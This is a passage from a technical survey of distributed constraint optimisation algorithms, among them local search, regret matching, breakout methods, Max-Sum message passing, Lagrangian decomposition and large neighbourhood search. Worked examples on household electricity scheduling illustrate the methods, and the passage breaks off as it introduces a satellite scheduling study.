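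Raising $k$ also reduces the number of places where a search can get stuck. If there are no ties, two different $k$-optimal choices must differ in more than $k$ values, since otherwise the agents whose values differ could move together from the worse choice to the better. Pearce and colleagues noticed that error-correcting codes must satisfy the same condition, and used the known limits on the size of such codes to bound the number of $k$-optimal choices. Ten agents with two values each have 1,024 joint choices. By these limits, at most 512 can be 1-optimal, at most 93 can be 2-optimal and at most 51 can be 3-optimal.

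But larger groups take more computation. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Fioretto and colleagues describe algorithms that solve each group exactly with DPOP, whose tables grow exponentially with $k$ if the agents in a group are all neighbours. Moving from single agents to pairs is often worthwhile, but much larger groups require the heavy computation that local search was supposed to avoid.

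### Why a DCOP is a potential game

As the first section mentioned, a DCOP is a potential game if every agent counts the shared costs in full as its own. To see why, let $c_i$ be the sum of all the cost functions that involve agent $i$, and let $C$ be the global cost. If agent $i$ changes its value from $x_i$ to $x_i'$ while everyone else's values, written $x_{-i}$, stay the same, the cost functions that don't involve agent $i$ can't change. Therefore

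$$c_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - c_i(x_i, x_{-i}) = C(x_i', x_{-i}) - C(x_i, x_{-i})$$

A game with this property is an exact potential game, and $C$ is its potential. Chapman and colleagues use two consequences of this. First, the global optimum is a pure Nash equilibrium, a joint choice from which no agent gains by moving alone, so at least one such equilibrium always exists. Second, if agents move one at a time, and only when doing so lowers their own cost, they must eventually stop, because each move also lowers $C$ and there are finitely many joint choices.

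The agents stop at a 1-optimal point, which need not be a global optimum. In the household example, 12 of the 14 equilibria are the stuck choices. The equation also covers only one move at a time, so it doesn't rule out thrashing when several agents move at once.

By treating every DCOP as a potential game, Chapman and colleagues could take algorithms from computer science and game theory apart and compare the pieces. Each algorithm has a way of scoring values, a rule for choosing one, and a schedule for who may move:

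| Algorithm | What an agent scores | How it chooses | Who moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Current cost | Best value | Each agent with probability $p$ |
| MGM | Current cost | Best value | Largest gain among neighbours |
| Spatial adaptive play | Current cost | At random, favouring low costs | One random agent at a time |
| Fictitious play | Average cost against past choices | Best value | Everyone |
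| Regret matching | Average regret | At random, in proportion to regret | Everyone, with some agents staying put |

Spatial adaptive play can leave a local optimum because it sometimes accepts a worse value. An agent chooses a value with cost $c$ with probability proportional to $e^{-c/\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the temperature. Suppose the loads are 7 and 5, and A, which is in the fuller hour, gets a turn. Staying leaves the grid cost at 2, and moving raises it to 8. With $\eta = 6$, A moves 27% of the time, and E can then bring the cost down to 0. But at the same temperature, a household with a load of 2 leaves the optimum 21% of the time it gets a turn. If the temperature is lowered gradually, the agents provably converge to the global optimum. This may take far too long in a large problem, because the proof assumes they can keep exploring indefinitely.

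### Learning from regret

In regret matching, an agent looks back over all the earlier rounds and asks how much it would have saved by always using some other value. After $T$ rounds, agent $i$'s regret for value $x$ is

$$R_i^T(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[c_i(x_i^t, x_{-i}^t) - c_i(x, x_{-i}^t)\Big]$$

where $x_i^t$ is the value it used in round $t$ and $x_{-i}^t$ are the others' values. It then draws its next value with probabilities

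$$\sigma_i^{T+1}(x) = \frac{\max(0, R_i^T(x))}{\sum_{x'} \max(0, R_i^T(x'))}$$

If no regret is positive, it chooses uniformly at random.

Suppose the households again start together in the earlier hour. After the first round, A and B have a regret of 54 for the later hour, and C, D and E have a regret of 40. None of them has any regret for the earlier hour, so they all move to the later one. In the second round, each household builds up a regret for the earlier hour equal to its regret for the later one, so in the third round it chooses either hour with equal probability. The households therefore switch together only once before spreading out, and nobody has to choose a $p$.

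Regret matching guarantees that an agent's average regret shrinks towards zero, at a rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, but not that any particular joint choice is good. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore use it to explore and keep the best joint choice it finds. In a real network, this requires extra messages, because no agent can see the global cost by itself. MGM doesn't need these messages, because its last joint choice is always its best.

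In a 2021 application of regret matching to DCOPs, the agents chose in sequence along a pseudo-tree. The later version by Zilberstein and colleagues needs only messages between neighbours. They also tested variants from recent work on solving games. One resets negative regrets to zero, so that agents can quickly choose a value again despite its bad history. Others give old rounds less weight or use a prediction of the next round's regret.

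Their comparison used 60 problems in which each agent chooses one of three colours and tries to differ from its neighbours. The problems had 10, 20, 30, 50 or 100 agents. Half were random graphs, and half were scale-free networks, in which a few agents have many neighbours. Each algorithm ran ten times on each problem for up to 30 seconds, with settings the researchers had tuned on other graphs. The learning methods did worse than DSA, but as well as or better than MGM-2, a breakout method and a version of Max-Sum, in which neighbours exchange summaries of costs.

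That exception matters because DSA is simpler than regret matching and needs no memory of earlier rounds. The researchers used DSA-C with $p = 0.5$, after finding that 0.3 and 0.5 worked best. Colouring problems have many ties, since two colours often cause the same number of conflicts, so moves that leave the number of conflicts unchanged may have helped. Most of the regret-matching variants performed about equally well, which suggests the refinements matter little on these problems. They were much more useful in satellite scheduling, where the researchers combined them with a method for splitting the problem.

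They also tried two common ways of stabilising a search, and both made regret matching worse. Damping lets an agent's probabilities change only gradually, and inertia makes it sometimes keep its old value. The researchers prove that inertia can destroy the guarantee on regret. If an agent repeats its last value more than half the time, an opponent that always penalises repetition can make its regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Neighbours in a DCOP don't try to punish each other, so the experiments are a better reason than the proof to leave inertia out.

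### Making old conflicts more expensive

Breakout methods change the problem when the search gets stuck. The original distributed breakout algorithm was for constraints that are either satisfied or broken. When an agent and its neighbours can't improve, the agent raises the weight of every broken constraint it is involved in, until moving becomes worthwhile. Zhang showed in *Distributed Breakout Revisited* that the algorithm finds a solution in $O(n^2)$ steps if the constraint graph has no cycles. With cycles it may never finish, so Zhang proposed adding randomness. In *Distributed stochastic search and distributed breakout*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues later compared breakout with DSA on optimisation problems from sensor networks.

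The generalised distributed breakout algorithm (GDBA) extends the idea to costs. The implementer has to define when a cost counts as "violated", for example whenever it is above the lowest entry in its table. They also have to choose whether a penalty is added to a cost or multiplies it, and whether the penalty applies to one entry, a row, a column or the whole table.

For example, suppose A, C and D are in the earlier hour and B and E in the later, so the loads are 7 and 5. Four pairs share an hour and incur a cost: A and C, A and D, C and D, and B and E. The agents double these four entries. C's apparent cost is now 40 if it stays and 20 if it moves, so it moves. E and then D also move, but the true cost stays at 2 throughout and the agents get stuck again. They double the entries that now apply. B then moves, which raises the true cost to 8, and E's next move brings it to 0. The search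 would continue to add penalties after that, so the agents also have to remember their best joint choice.

In practice, GDBA often does no better than DSA when every combination of values has its own cost. *GDBA Revisited* traced this to three faults:

- It penalises almost everything. In a table of 100 random costs, usually only one entry is the lowest, so nearly every pair of neighbours counts as violated. If all the costs rise together, the agents' preferences barely change.
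- Penalties only ever grow, even on costs that are now close to their minimum.
- Each agent updates its own copy of a penalty. If one agent is stuck and its neighbour isn't, their copies can differ, and the agents are then no longer minimising the same function.

The paper's replacement, distributed guided local search (DGLS), changes each of these. An agent penalises a cost $f$ with probability $(f - f_{\min})/(f_{\max} - f_{\min})$, which rises from 0 at the lowest entry in its table, $f_{\min}$, to 1 at the highest, $f_{\max}$. Agents multiply all penalties by a factor $\gamma$ in every round, so none can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that adds a penalty also tells the neighbour involved, so that both copies match. The agents therefore play a potential game in every round, with the penalised total as its potential.

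Some combinations of settings are not useful. Adding the same penalty to every entry in a table leaves the differences between them unchanged, so it doesn't affect any agent's choice. *GDBA Revisited* proves that this version of GDBA behaves exactly like MGM.

The experiments covered five types of problem, most with 120 agents, and ran each algorithm 20 times on each of 100 instances per benchmark. DGLS beat DSA, MGM-2 and GDBA on all five types. Damped Max-Sum, a slowed-down version of Max-Sum, came closest overall. It performed about as well as DGLS on random problems and scale-free networks, but DGLS was about 4–6% better on grids, 5–9% better on meeting scheduling and 61–66% better on weighted graph colouring. The original GDBA was second best on the last two, where it adds fewer penalties because many entries in a table share the minimum.

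Removing one change at a time on sparse random problems showed that the selective penalties mattered most. Without them, DGLS was only slightly better than DSA. Shrinking the penalties also made a large difference, and keeping the copies synchronised gave a smaller but consistent improvement.

The size of DGLS's lead over DSA is less certain. The researchers picked the best DGLS settings for each class of problem but ran DSA with a fixed $p$ of 0.8, and lower values worked better in the 2026 colouring experiments. Those experiments tested GDBA with different settings and didn't include DGLS, so neither paper shows whether DGLS would beat a well-tuned DSA or regret matching. All three take little computation, so a modeller can try them on a few typical problems, starting with DSA at several values of $p$.

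## Passing cost summaries between neighbours

In Max-Sum, neighbouring agents tell each other how much each possible value would cost, whereas in local search they share the value they currently hold. Max-Sum is a form of belief propagation, a technique also used in probabilistic reasoning and error-correcting codes. Farinelli, Rogers and colleagues (2008) applied it to coordination between small devices in *Decentralised coordination of low-power embedded devices using the max-sum algorithm*. The method is more accurately called Min-Sum when agents minimise costs, but DCOP researchers call it Max-Sum whether agents are minimising or maximising.

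### The factor graph and its messages

Max-Sum runs on a factor graph, which has one node for each variable and one for each cost function. Edges connect each function node to the variables the function depends on. Each agent runs the nodes of its own variables, and one of the agents involved in a cost function runs that function's node.

Every message is a list with one cost for each value of a variable. Variable node $x$ sends function node $f$ the sum of what all the other function nodes have told it:

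$$Q_{x \to f}(d) = \sum_{g \in N_x \setminus \{f\}} R_{g \to x}(d) - \alpha$$

Here $N_x$ is the set of function nodes connected to $x$. The constant $\alpha$ stops the numbers from growing and doesn't affect any choice, because only the differences between values matter. In the other direction, $f$ tells $x$ the lowest cost it can find for each value $d$:

$$R_{f \to x}(d) = \min_{\mathbf{v}:\, v_x = d} \Big[ f(\mathbf{v}) + \sum_{y \in N_f \setminus \{x\}} Q_{y \to f}(v_y) \Big]$$

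The minimum is over all combinations $\mathbf{v}$ of values for the variables in $f$ that give $x$ the value $d$. Each agent adds up all the $R$ messages its variable receives and chooses the value with the lowest total. *Conditional Max-Sum for Asynchronous Multiagent Decision Making* (2025) presents a variant for agents that decide asynchronously and interprets the $Q$ messages as an agent's current "intents".

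### A chain of three households

Suppose household C shares one cable with A and another with D, and households affect each other only if they share a cable. In the earlier cost tables, the cost is 12 if A and C use the same hour, and 8 if C and D do. Each of the three also has a discomfort cost of 1 for using the later hour.

In the table below, each pair of numbers gives the cost of the earlier hour, then the later one. AC and CD are the two shared cost functions. The discomfort nodes always send (0, 1), and all other messages start at (0, 0). In each round, the variable nodes send first and the function nodes then reply. I leave out $\alpha$.

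| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A to AC, and D to CD | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| C to AC, and C to CD | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| AC to A, and CD to D | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| AC to C, and CD to C | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Total at A, and at D | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Total at C | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

For example, if C uses the earlier hour, node AC compares a cost of 12 if A uses it too with a cost of 1 if A moves to the later hour, and sends C the lower cost, 1. After the first round, C prefers the later hour, but A and D have no preference. In the second round, C's message to AC also includes the costs it received from CD, and its message to CD includes those it received from AC. A and D now choose the earlier hour. The global cost is 1, the optimum, and further rounds change nothing.

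The final totals are also exact, so A's total of 2 for the later hour is the lowest possible global cost if A uses that hour.

Passing cost summaries works here because the graph has no cycles. Cutting any edge would split it into two parts, and a message along that edge summarises everything in the part it comes from. A node leaves the recipient's message out of its reply, so no cost returns to its source. The messages reaching a variable therefore include every cost function exactly once. DPOP uses the same principle when it sends tables up a tree. The number of rounds Max-Sum needs depends on the graph's diameter, as *Improving Max-Sum through Decimation to Solve Loopy Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2017) notes.

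Ties need extra care even on a tree. If nobody minded the later hour, every message in the example would be (0, 0), and households breaking ties at random could easily pick the same hour. Agents can avoid this by passing their choices down the tree, as in DPOP.

### What goes wrong on a cycle

Now suppose A and D also share a cable and pay 12 for using the same hour. The best choice is for A to use the later hour and C and D the earlier one, at a cost of 9. But the three households always have identical totals, so they move together:

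| Round | Total at each household | Everyone chooses | Global cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | later | 35 |
| 2 | (2, 3) | earlier | 32 |
| 3 | (4, 3) | later | 35 |
| 4 | (4, 5) | earlier | 32 |

This continues forever. A's discomfort passes through C and D and returns to A, which counts it again as a new cost. By round 100 the totals are (100, 101), although the true lowest costs for A's two hours are 10 and 9. Subtracting $\alpha$ would keep the numbers small, but the households would still switch back and forth.

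*Balancing exploration and exploitation in incomplete Min/Max-sum inference for distributed constraint optimization* (Zivan, Parash and colleagues, 2017) identifies a related fault. Each function node's calculation uses whichever values of the other variables give that node the best result, and two nodes can use different values for the same variable. The resulting total may not match any possible joint assignment.

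Long cycles tend to be less of a problem than short ones. In sparse random graphs, the area around most nodes looks like a tree, and *On the Slow Convergence to Trivial Solutions of Algorithms for Hard Optimization* (2026) uses this property to analyse this kind of message passing. But according to *Exploiting Structure in the Boolean Weighted Constraint Satisfaction Problem* (2026), there is still no complete theory of when the messages converge.

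### Damping and splitting

Damping makes messages change more slowly. An agent computes its new message $\hat{m}_k$ as usual but sends a mixture of it and the previous one:

$$m_k = \lambda m_{k-1} + (1 - \lambda)\hat{m}_k$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the three households stop switching after the first round, but each then has equal totals for its two hours, so it can't use the messages to choose between them.

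Damping also delays information. *Governing convergence of Max-sum on DCOPs through damping and splitting* (Cohen, Galiki and Zivan, 2020) describes a chain in which a cost of 100 at one end has to outweigh a cost of 99 at the other. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the damped message takes 44 rounds to rise above 99. No agent sees the whole graph, so agents can't tell when it is a tree and turn damping off.

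The same paper tests damping on random problems with 50 or 100 agents, ten values each, and 10% or 70% of pairs as neighbours. It uses 50 problems of each kind and runs each algorithm for 5,000 rounds. Plain Max-Sum did poorly. With $\lambda = 0.9$ the messages usually failed to converge, but the best joint choice the agents reached along the way was better than DSA's best. On the problems with 100 agents, their choice in a typical round was worse than DSA's. Damping therefore seems to help mainly by leading the agents through good choices, and they need extra messages to recognise and remember the best one. The comparison may be a little unfair to DSA, which used $p = 0.7$ throughout, a high setting for agents with dozens of neighbours.

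Splitting replaces each cost function with two whose costs add up to the original. If each has half the original costs, a variable still sends its full message to both, so the messages are larger relative to the costs in the tables. In the chain with costs of 100 and 99, splitting the second cost cuts the delay from 44 rounds to 7. Cohen and colleagues found that when splitting was combined with damping, the messages converged within a few tens of rounds. An uneven split of 95% and 5% converged more slowly but often passed through better solutions.

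Splitting doubles the number of messages that variable nodes have to send, and it creates cycles even in a tree. On one problem with three variables and two cost functions, which plain Max-Sum would solve exactly, the split version switched between suboptimal choices until the researchers added damping.

### Sending messages in one direction at a time

Max-Sum_ADVP orders the variables and sends messages only forwards in one phase, then only backwards in the next. Messages can't go round a cycle within a phase, so they stop changing after at most $2n$ rounds for $n$ agents. From the third phase, agents also send the values they have chosen, and function nodes ignore combinations that contradict those values.

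In the triangle, with the order A, C, D, the first two phases give A totals of 4 and 3, so it chooses the later hour and announces this in the third phase. C then chooses the earlier hour to avoid a cost of 12. D has to share an hour with one of them and chooses C, because that costs 8 instead of 12. The result is the optimum of 9.

Zivan and colleagues prove that, if every cost function covers two variables, the global cost never rises after the fourth phase and the agents eventually settle on a solution. No agent can improve that solution alone, so the agents can get stuck in a local optimum, as in MGM. The agents also have to agree on an order and wait for each phase to finish. Chen, Deng and Wu point out in *An Iterative Refined Max-sum_AD Algorithm* that starting to share values at the wrong time can lead to a poor result.

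### Removing edges and bounding the error

Bounded Max-Sum removes edges until the factor graph is a tree. Rogers, Farinelli and colleagues (2010), who introduced it in *Bounded Approximate Decentralised Coordination via the Max-Sum Algorithm*, give each edge a weight equal to the most that the variable can change the function:

$$w_{fx} = \max_{\mathbf{v} \setminus v_x} \Big[ \max_{v_x} f(\mathbf{v}) - \min_{v_x} f(\mathbf{v}) \Big]$$

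The agents keep the heaviest edges that form a tree. If a variable loses its edge to a function, the function node uses the worst value for that variable. Max-Sum then solves the tree exactly. The paper works with rewards, but the bound also applies to costs. If the tree's optimal cost is $M$ and the removed weights add up to $B$, the true optimum is at least $M - B$.

In the triangle, the edges of the three cost functions have weights of 12, 12 and 8. The agents can cut D's edge to node CD, which then adds a cost of 8 whichever hour C takes. The tree's optimum puts A in the later hour and C and D in the earlier one, at a cost of 9. This is also the true optimum, but the agents can only conclude that the optimum lies between 9 − 8 = 1 and 9.

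The bounds were tighter in the paper's experiments, where agents had three values each and an average of two or three links. On random graphs, the bound typically guaranteed that the best possible reward was at most 1.23 times the reward found. On one problem with 16 agents, the largest for which a version of Adopt finished within five hours, plain Max-Sum reached 98.8% of the optimum and Bounded Max-Sum reached 93.5%. These percentages are less impressive because the rewards varied by only about a third around their mean, so even a random choice would probably have earned at least two-thirds of the optimum.

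Dense graphs lose many more edges. The five households have ten pairwise cost functions, and six of them must lose an edge. With 1,000 households, 498,501 of the 499,500 functions must lose one. Cohen and colleagues found that Bounded Max-Sum gave relatively poor solutions on their random problems.

### Costs that depend on everyone

A function node for $m$ variables with $d$ values each checks $d^m$ combinations, which is easy for pairs but not for a cost that depends on everyone's total. If the grid cost is a single function over all five households, the factor graph is a star with no cycles, and Max-Sum is exact. But one agent then solves the whole problem by exhaustive search, trying all 32 joint choices at the function node. With 1,000 households and ten plans each, there would be $10^{1000}$ combinations. Splitting the cost into pairwise functions leaves only 100 combinations per node,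 but every three households then form a cycle.

Some functions over many variables have a structure that makes their messages faster to compute. Suppose at most one agent may take a task. The function node's message to an agent about the cost of not taking the task depends only on which other agent, if any, would take it at the lowest cost. The node can compute this for every agent by finding the two agents with the lowest costs, without checking $2^m$ combinations. Pujol-Gonzalez (2014) uses structures of this kind in *Scaling DCOP algorithms for cooperative multi-agent coordination* to reduce Max-Sum's work from exponential to polynomial, but warns that such models are harder to design.

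When there are two hours and loads are whole numbers, the node can use the list of possible totals described earlier, but the agent running the node would still do most of the computation and see every household's load.

### Sampling

Distributed Gibbs draws values at random instead of passing cost summaries. Agents form a pseudo-tree, as in Adopt, and choose in turn from the root downwards. Each agent uses the choices it already knows about to calculate a probability for each of its values, then draws a value and tells its neighbours. Cost information then travels back up the tree. Fioretto and colleagues note that an agent stores only its neighbours' current values and that messages have a constant size. The agents can say how likely the answer is to be within a given error, and this guarantee improves with more rounds. The survey advises against using the method when some combinations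 of values are forbidden, because it relies on costs that change smoothly.

### When to use Max-Sum instead of local moves

Max-Sum is the natural choice when the factor graph is a tree and each cost function covers only a few variables. It is exact on trees, where DSA and MGM can still stop at a suboptimal solution. It is also worth trying on sparse graphs with a few long cycles, preferably with damping and splitting. Bounded Max-Sum can provide a guarantee for a particular problem if the user needs one, and the weights of the dependencies it removes indicate how loose that guarantee will be.

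Max-Sum is also worth considering when costs are asymmetric. It can give each agent's costs their own function node, and Zivan, Parash and Naveh found in *Applying Max-Sum to Asymmetric Distributed Constraint Optimization* that most versions did about as well on asymmetric problems as on symmetric ones. Ordinary local search does badly on asymmetric problems.

Fioretto and colleagues favour MGM and DSA when variables have many values. With 121 plans per household, a Max-Sum function node for one pair of households checks 14,641 combinations per round, while a DSA agent makes 121 comparisons per neighbour. MGM and DSA are also the safer starting point when a cost on the total makes every household a neighbour of every other. Damped Max-Sum can do well on dense problems, but it needs thousands of rounds and a way to store the best choice.

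## Splitting a large problem into parts

The algorithms described so far treat a problem as one network of variables, even when most details each concern only one agent. A satellite, for example, has strict limits on its memory and on where it can point its camera, but other satellites only need to know which requests it will handle. If agents can split such a problem into parts, each can solve its own part with an ordinary centralised solver. The costs and limits that connect the parts make this difficult.

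### Separating private variables from shared ones

*Multi-Variable Agent Decomposition for DCOPs* (Fioretto, Yeoh and Pontelli, 2016) divides each agent's variables into two groups. Interface variables share a cost function with another agent's variable, and the rest are private. Once an agent has fixed its interface variables, its private choices don't affect other agents.

In their example, agent 0 controls $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$, agent 1 controls $x_3$ and $x_4$, and every variable is 0 or 1. Each agent's own variables all share costs with one another, but only $x_0$ and $x_3$ connect the two agents. For any connected pair, the cost is 7 if both are 0, 3 if both are 1, 2 if only the lower-numbered variable is 1, and 10 if only the higher-numbered one is. Each agent finds its best private choice for each value of its interface variable:

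| $x_0$ | $x_3$ | Agent 0's lowest private cost | Cost between $x_0$ and $x_3$ | Agent 1's lowest private cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 | 7 | 33 |
| 0 | 1 | 19 | 10 | 2 | 31 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 16 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 12 |

The agents compare four combinations instead of 32. Asynchronous forward bounding sends 13 messages on this problem. If the modeller treats every variable as a separate virtual agent, the algorithm sends 98 messages between the two real agents and another 60 within them.

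This split still gives an optimal answer if both the algorithm between the agents and the solver inside each agent are complete. The agents also reveal no extra private information.

The usual alternatives to this split are to create virtual agents or to merge all of an agent's variables into one, as in the plan-selection form. In tests of all three approaches, each agent controlled 16 weather radars with four scanning directions each. Merging failed even with two agents, because each agent's merged variable would have $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion, values. With virtual agents, forward bounding took 178 seconds for six agents and exceeded the ten-minute limit for eight. With the split, forward bounding took 3 seconds for six agents and 42 seconds for ten.

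Virtual agents can also add communication and weaken privacy, because algorithms based on pseudo-trees may place one agent's variables in distant parts of the tree, as Grinshpoun (2016) notes in *Clustering variables by their agents*. *Asynchronous Partial Overlay* (2011) suggests a different way to keep an agent's variables together. The agent can summarise its private part of the problem as a single constraint over the variables linked to other agents. It then sends this constraint to any agent that asks for a link, although this reveals the whole summary at once.

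Splitting the problem helps less as more variables become interface variables. The number of private solutions DPOP has to store, for example, grows exponentially with the number of interface variables. When every variable was an interface variable, the split made DPOP slower.

Household electricity is difficult to split into parts because every appliance adds to the shared load. The modeller can add an interface variable for each household's load profile and make the appliance times private. This removes duplicate plans, as before, but the reduction is modest. Two machines that each use one unit for one hour of the day have 576 possible schedules, which produce 300 different load profiles. The shared cost also still connects every household.

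### Putting prices on the connections

In some problems, each agent has detailed limits of its own, and the agents share only one rule, such as that each job must go to exactly one of them. *A New Approach to Distributed Task Assignment using Lagrangian Decomposition* (Hirayama, 2006) studies this problem. Agent $k$ earns a profit $p_{kj}$ from job $j$, which uses some of the agent's limited capacity. Without the shared rule, each agent could choose its own most profitable set of jobs. Hirayama drops the rule and gives each job a price $\mu_j$, which agents subtract from the job's profit when they choose. Nobody pays these prices, which serve only to guide the agents' choices.

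Adding all the prices to the agents' best results gives

$$L(\mu) = \sum_j \mu_j + \sum_k \max_{x_k} \sum_j (p_{kj} - \mu_j)\,x_{kj}$$

where $x_{kj}$ is 1 if agent $k$ chooses job $j$ and 0 otherwise, and each maximum covers the sets of jobs that fit within that agent's capacity.

For any prices, $L(\mu)$ is at least as large as the best possible total profit. If each agent takes its jobs from the optimal assignment, each job has exactly one agent. The agents then subtract each price once and the first sum adds it back, so the result is the optimal profit. Agents that choose freely do at least as well. If their free choices happen to cover each job exactly once, the prices cancel in the same way, so their total profit equals $L(\mu)$ and the assignment is optimal.

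After each round, neighbours exchange their choices and update the prices:

$$\mu_j \leftarrow \mu_j + \ell\,\frac{n_j - 1}{|S_j|}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of agents that chose job $j$, $|S_j|$ is the number that could have chosen it, and $\ell$ is the step length. The price rises when several agents choose a job and falls when none do. The bound holds only if all agents use the same prices. Agents can ensure this without a server by starting from the same values and waiting for every neighbour's message before each update.

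The step length has to be chosen carefully. Hirayama, Matsui and Yokoo (2011) note that a fixed rule is easy to run without central control and can give a good bound if it suits the problem. *A Bundle Method in Distributed Lagrangian Relaxation Protocol* (Hanada, Hirayama and Okimoto, 2016) treats the search for the best prices as a convex minimisation problem, which has no misleading local minima. It uses a bundle method, which uses information from earlier rounds.

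### Why prices may not be enough

Even the best prices can leave a gap between the bound and the true optimum. Suppose a rule requires exactly 6 units in each hour, and the five households want the least total discomfort. As before, A, C and D dislike the later hour, and the optimum puts A and B in that hour, for a total discomfort of 1.

A price of $\lambda$ per unit in the earlier hour can replace the rule. Each household then minimises its discomfort plus its charge. Subtracting $6\lambda$ from the total gives a lower bound on the optimum, because any joint choice that follows the rule has 6 units in that hour. For any positive price, B and E use the later hour.

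| Price $\lambda$ | A | C and D | Loads | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | earlier | earlier | 7, 5 | 0.2 |
| 1/3 | either | earlier | 7, 5 or 4, 8 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | later | earlier | 4, 8 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | later | later | 0, 12 | −0.6 |

The best bound is 1/3, while the optimum is 1, and no price leads the households to loads of 6 and 6. The gap arises because A can't divide its load. If A could move a third of it, both hours would carry 6 units and the discomfort would be 1/3. *Approximation Algorithms for the Multiply Constrained Assignment Problem* proves that, for the problem in its title, the best bound from prices always equals the optimum when assignments can be divided. In Hirayama's problem, agents choose whole jobs when they compute the bound, so the bound can be tighter, but a gap may remain.

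In the household example, if the price rises whenever the earlier hour has too much load and falls whenever it has too little, A will keep switching back and forth. Hirayama found that his protocol can loop in the same way, so he added random noise to the price changes. Agents can then hold slightly different prices for the same job, and when they do, the bound no longer holds. On four problems with 5 or 7 agents in a chain, the protocol never found a permitted assignment without noise, but with moderate noise it found one in 79 of 80 runs. The average profit on each problem with moderate noise was between 96.9% and 99.5% of the optimum.

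Hirayama (2007), in *An α-approximation Protocol for the Generalized Mutual Assignment Problem*, restores a guarantee by having each agent keep both a shared price and a noisy one for every job. The agent computes its best set of jobs at each set of prices, and uses the set chosen at the noisy prices only if, at the shared prices, it is worth at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best one. If the agents' choices then cover each job exactly once, summing over the agents gives a total profit of at least $\alpha L(\mu)$, and therefore at least $\alpha$ times the optimum. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the protocol exceeded 97% of the optimum on problems with 10 agents and 50 or 60 jobs. The drawbacks are that each agent solves two problems per round and the protocol needs many more rounds.

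Divide-and-coordinate algorithms extend this approach to DCOPs in general. Agents repeatedly solve their own parts and exchange information that changes those parts, until their choices agree. Hatano and Hirayama, in *DeQED*, describe a version that makes each part only slightly harder to solve and doesn't require agents to send each other their chosen values.

### Re-solving some variables while the rest stay fixed

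Large neighbourhood search starts with a value for every variable, frees some of the variables, looks for better values for them while the rest stay fixed, and repeats. When the five households are stuck with A, C and D in the earlier hour and B and E in the later one, freeing A and E allows the swap described above, which balances the loads. Freeing C and D improves nothing. Only one of the ten possible pairs leads to the optimum, compared with four of the ten possible groups of three.

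*Solving DCOPs with Distributed Large Neighborhood Search* (Fioretto, Dovier and colleagues, 2017) adapts this method to DCOPs. Each agent decides whether to free its own variable, at random or by a rule suited to the application. In one version, the free agents then run DPOP. A less demanding version ignores some of the reward functions between free agents so that the rest form a tree, and no message then needs more than one number per value. The free agents may also form several separate trees, which they can solve at the same time.

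The method produces an upper and a lower bound on the optimum as it runs, though the two may never meet. In the paper's example, four agents share five reward functions, each worth at most 10, so the optimum can't exceed 50. The random starting choice earns 10. In the first round, agent 2 stays fixed, and the tree among the other agents contains two functions that can earn at most 16 together. The other three functions can earn at most 30, so the upper bound falls to 46. The new joint choice earns 32. In the second round, agent 3 stays fixed, and the tree contains two different functions, also worth at most 16 together. The upper bound falls to 16 + 16 + 10 = 42, and the lower bound rises to 38.

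The rule for the upper bound is also flawed, because it can give too low a bound when trees share a function. The two trees in the example don't, but trees in later rounds may. Suppose three reward functions in a chain are worth at most 16, 0 and 12, and the optimum is 28. If the first tree contains the first two functions, the method splits their joint maximum of 16 evenly and records 8 for each. If the next tree contains the last two, the method splits their joint maximum of 12 into 6 each, but keeps the earlier 8 for the middle function. The upper bound is then 8 + 8 + 6 = 22, which is below the optimum. The paper's proof doesn't account for this case, so its reported error guarantees may be too optimistic.

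The solutions don't depend on this bound. On random problems with 10 to 200 agents, the tree version found the best solutions of all the algorithms tested. DSA's solutions were within 3% of the tree version's on problems with at least 20 agents, and with 200 agents DSA took 0.9 seconds while the tree version took 9 seconds.

The choice of which variables to free matters most when there are hard constraints. In meeting scheduling, freeing the times of meetings that clashed led to a valid timetable for 80% of problems with 20 meetings and 31% of those with 100. Choosing variables at random led to one for 12% of the smaller problems and none of the larger ones. The other local search algorithms almost never found a valid timetable.

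Researchers are also developing this method for centralised problems. *DRAGON* (2026) uses a language model to select the parts of a solution with the most room for improvement. In *Operation Parallelism in Large Neighborhood Search for Anytime Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Chan, Chen and colleagues free and repair several sets of paths at once.

### Grouping agents by place or by conflict

When agents affect mainly those nearby, a modeller can group them by location. Neighbourhood stochastic search, an earlier method for satellite scheduling, divides satellites and requests into groups geometrically and runs DSA within them. This saves many messages, but a group may miss a better choice that involves a satellite outside it. The grouping rule is also specific to satellites.

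Groups can also be based on current conflicts. *Dynamic Conflict Clustering with lightweight Learning and Strategic Repair* (Moghaddas and Caraffini, 2026) proposes a method for problems whose constraints are either satisfied or broken. Agents with no broken constraints stay inactive. The others form clusters whose members are connected by chains of broken constraints. The member with the fewest conflicts leads the cluster and coordinates repairs, starting with the member that has the most. If a change would help the cluster but cause or maintain a conflict with a neighbouring cluster, the leader postpones it until that cluster changes. Clusters that can't make progress alone may merge.

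In tests on solvable graph-colouring problems, adding a restart procedure that avoids recently unproductive states raised the method's success rate from 37.50% to 61.11% and cut the median number of messages per constraint from 12.493 to 6.503. These figures measure the effect of the restarts, not the contribution of the clustering. The method is incomplete, so it can fail to find a solution even when one exists.

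Conflict clusters are harder to use for optimisation, because an optimal joint choice can still have costs. With the pairwise tables, the lowest total cost for the five households is 42, and every pair that shares an hour adds to it. If any positive cost counts as a conflict, all five households remain active even at the optimum.

### Scheduling 60 satellites

The satellite study by Zilberstein and colleagues combines private subproblems with prices. A satellite's schedule depends on its orbit, turning speed, memory and opportunities to send data to the ground. A problem with one variable for every possible observation can have millions of variables. The study instead uses a top-level DCOP to assign each request to a satellite, and each satellite runs its own scheduler on the requests it receives.

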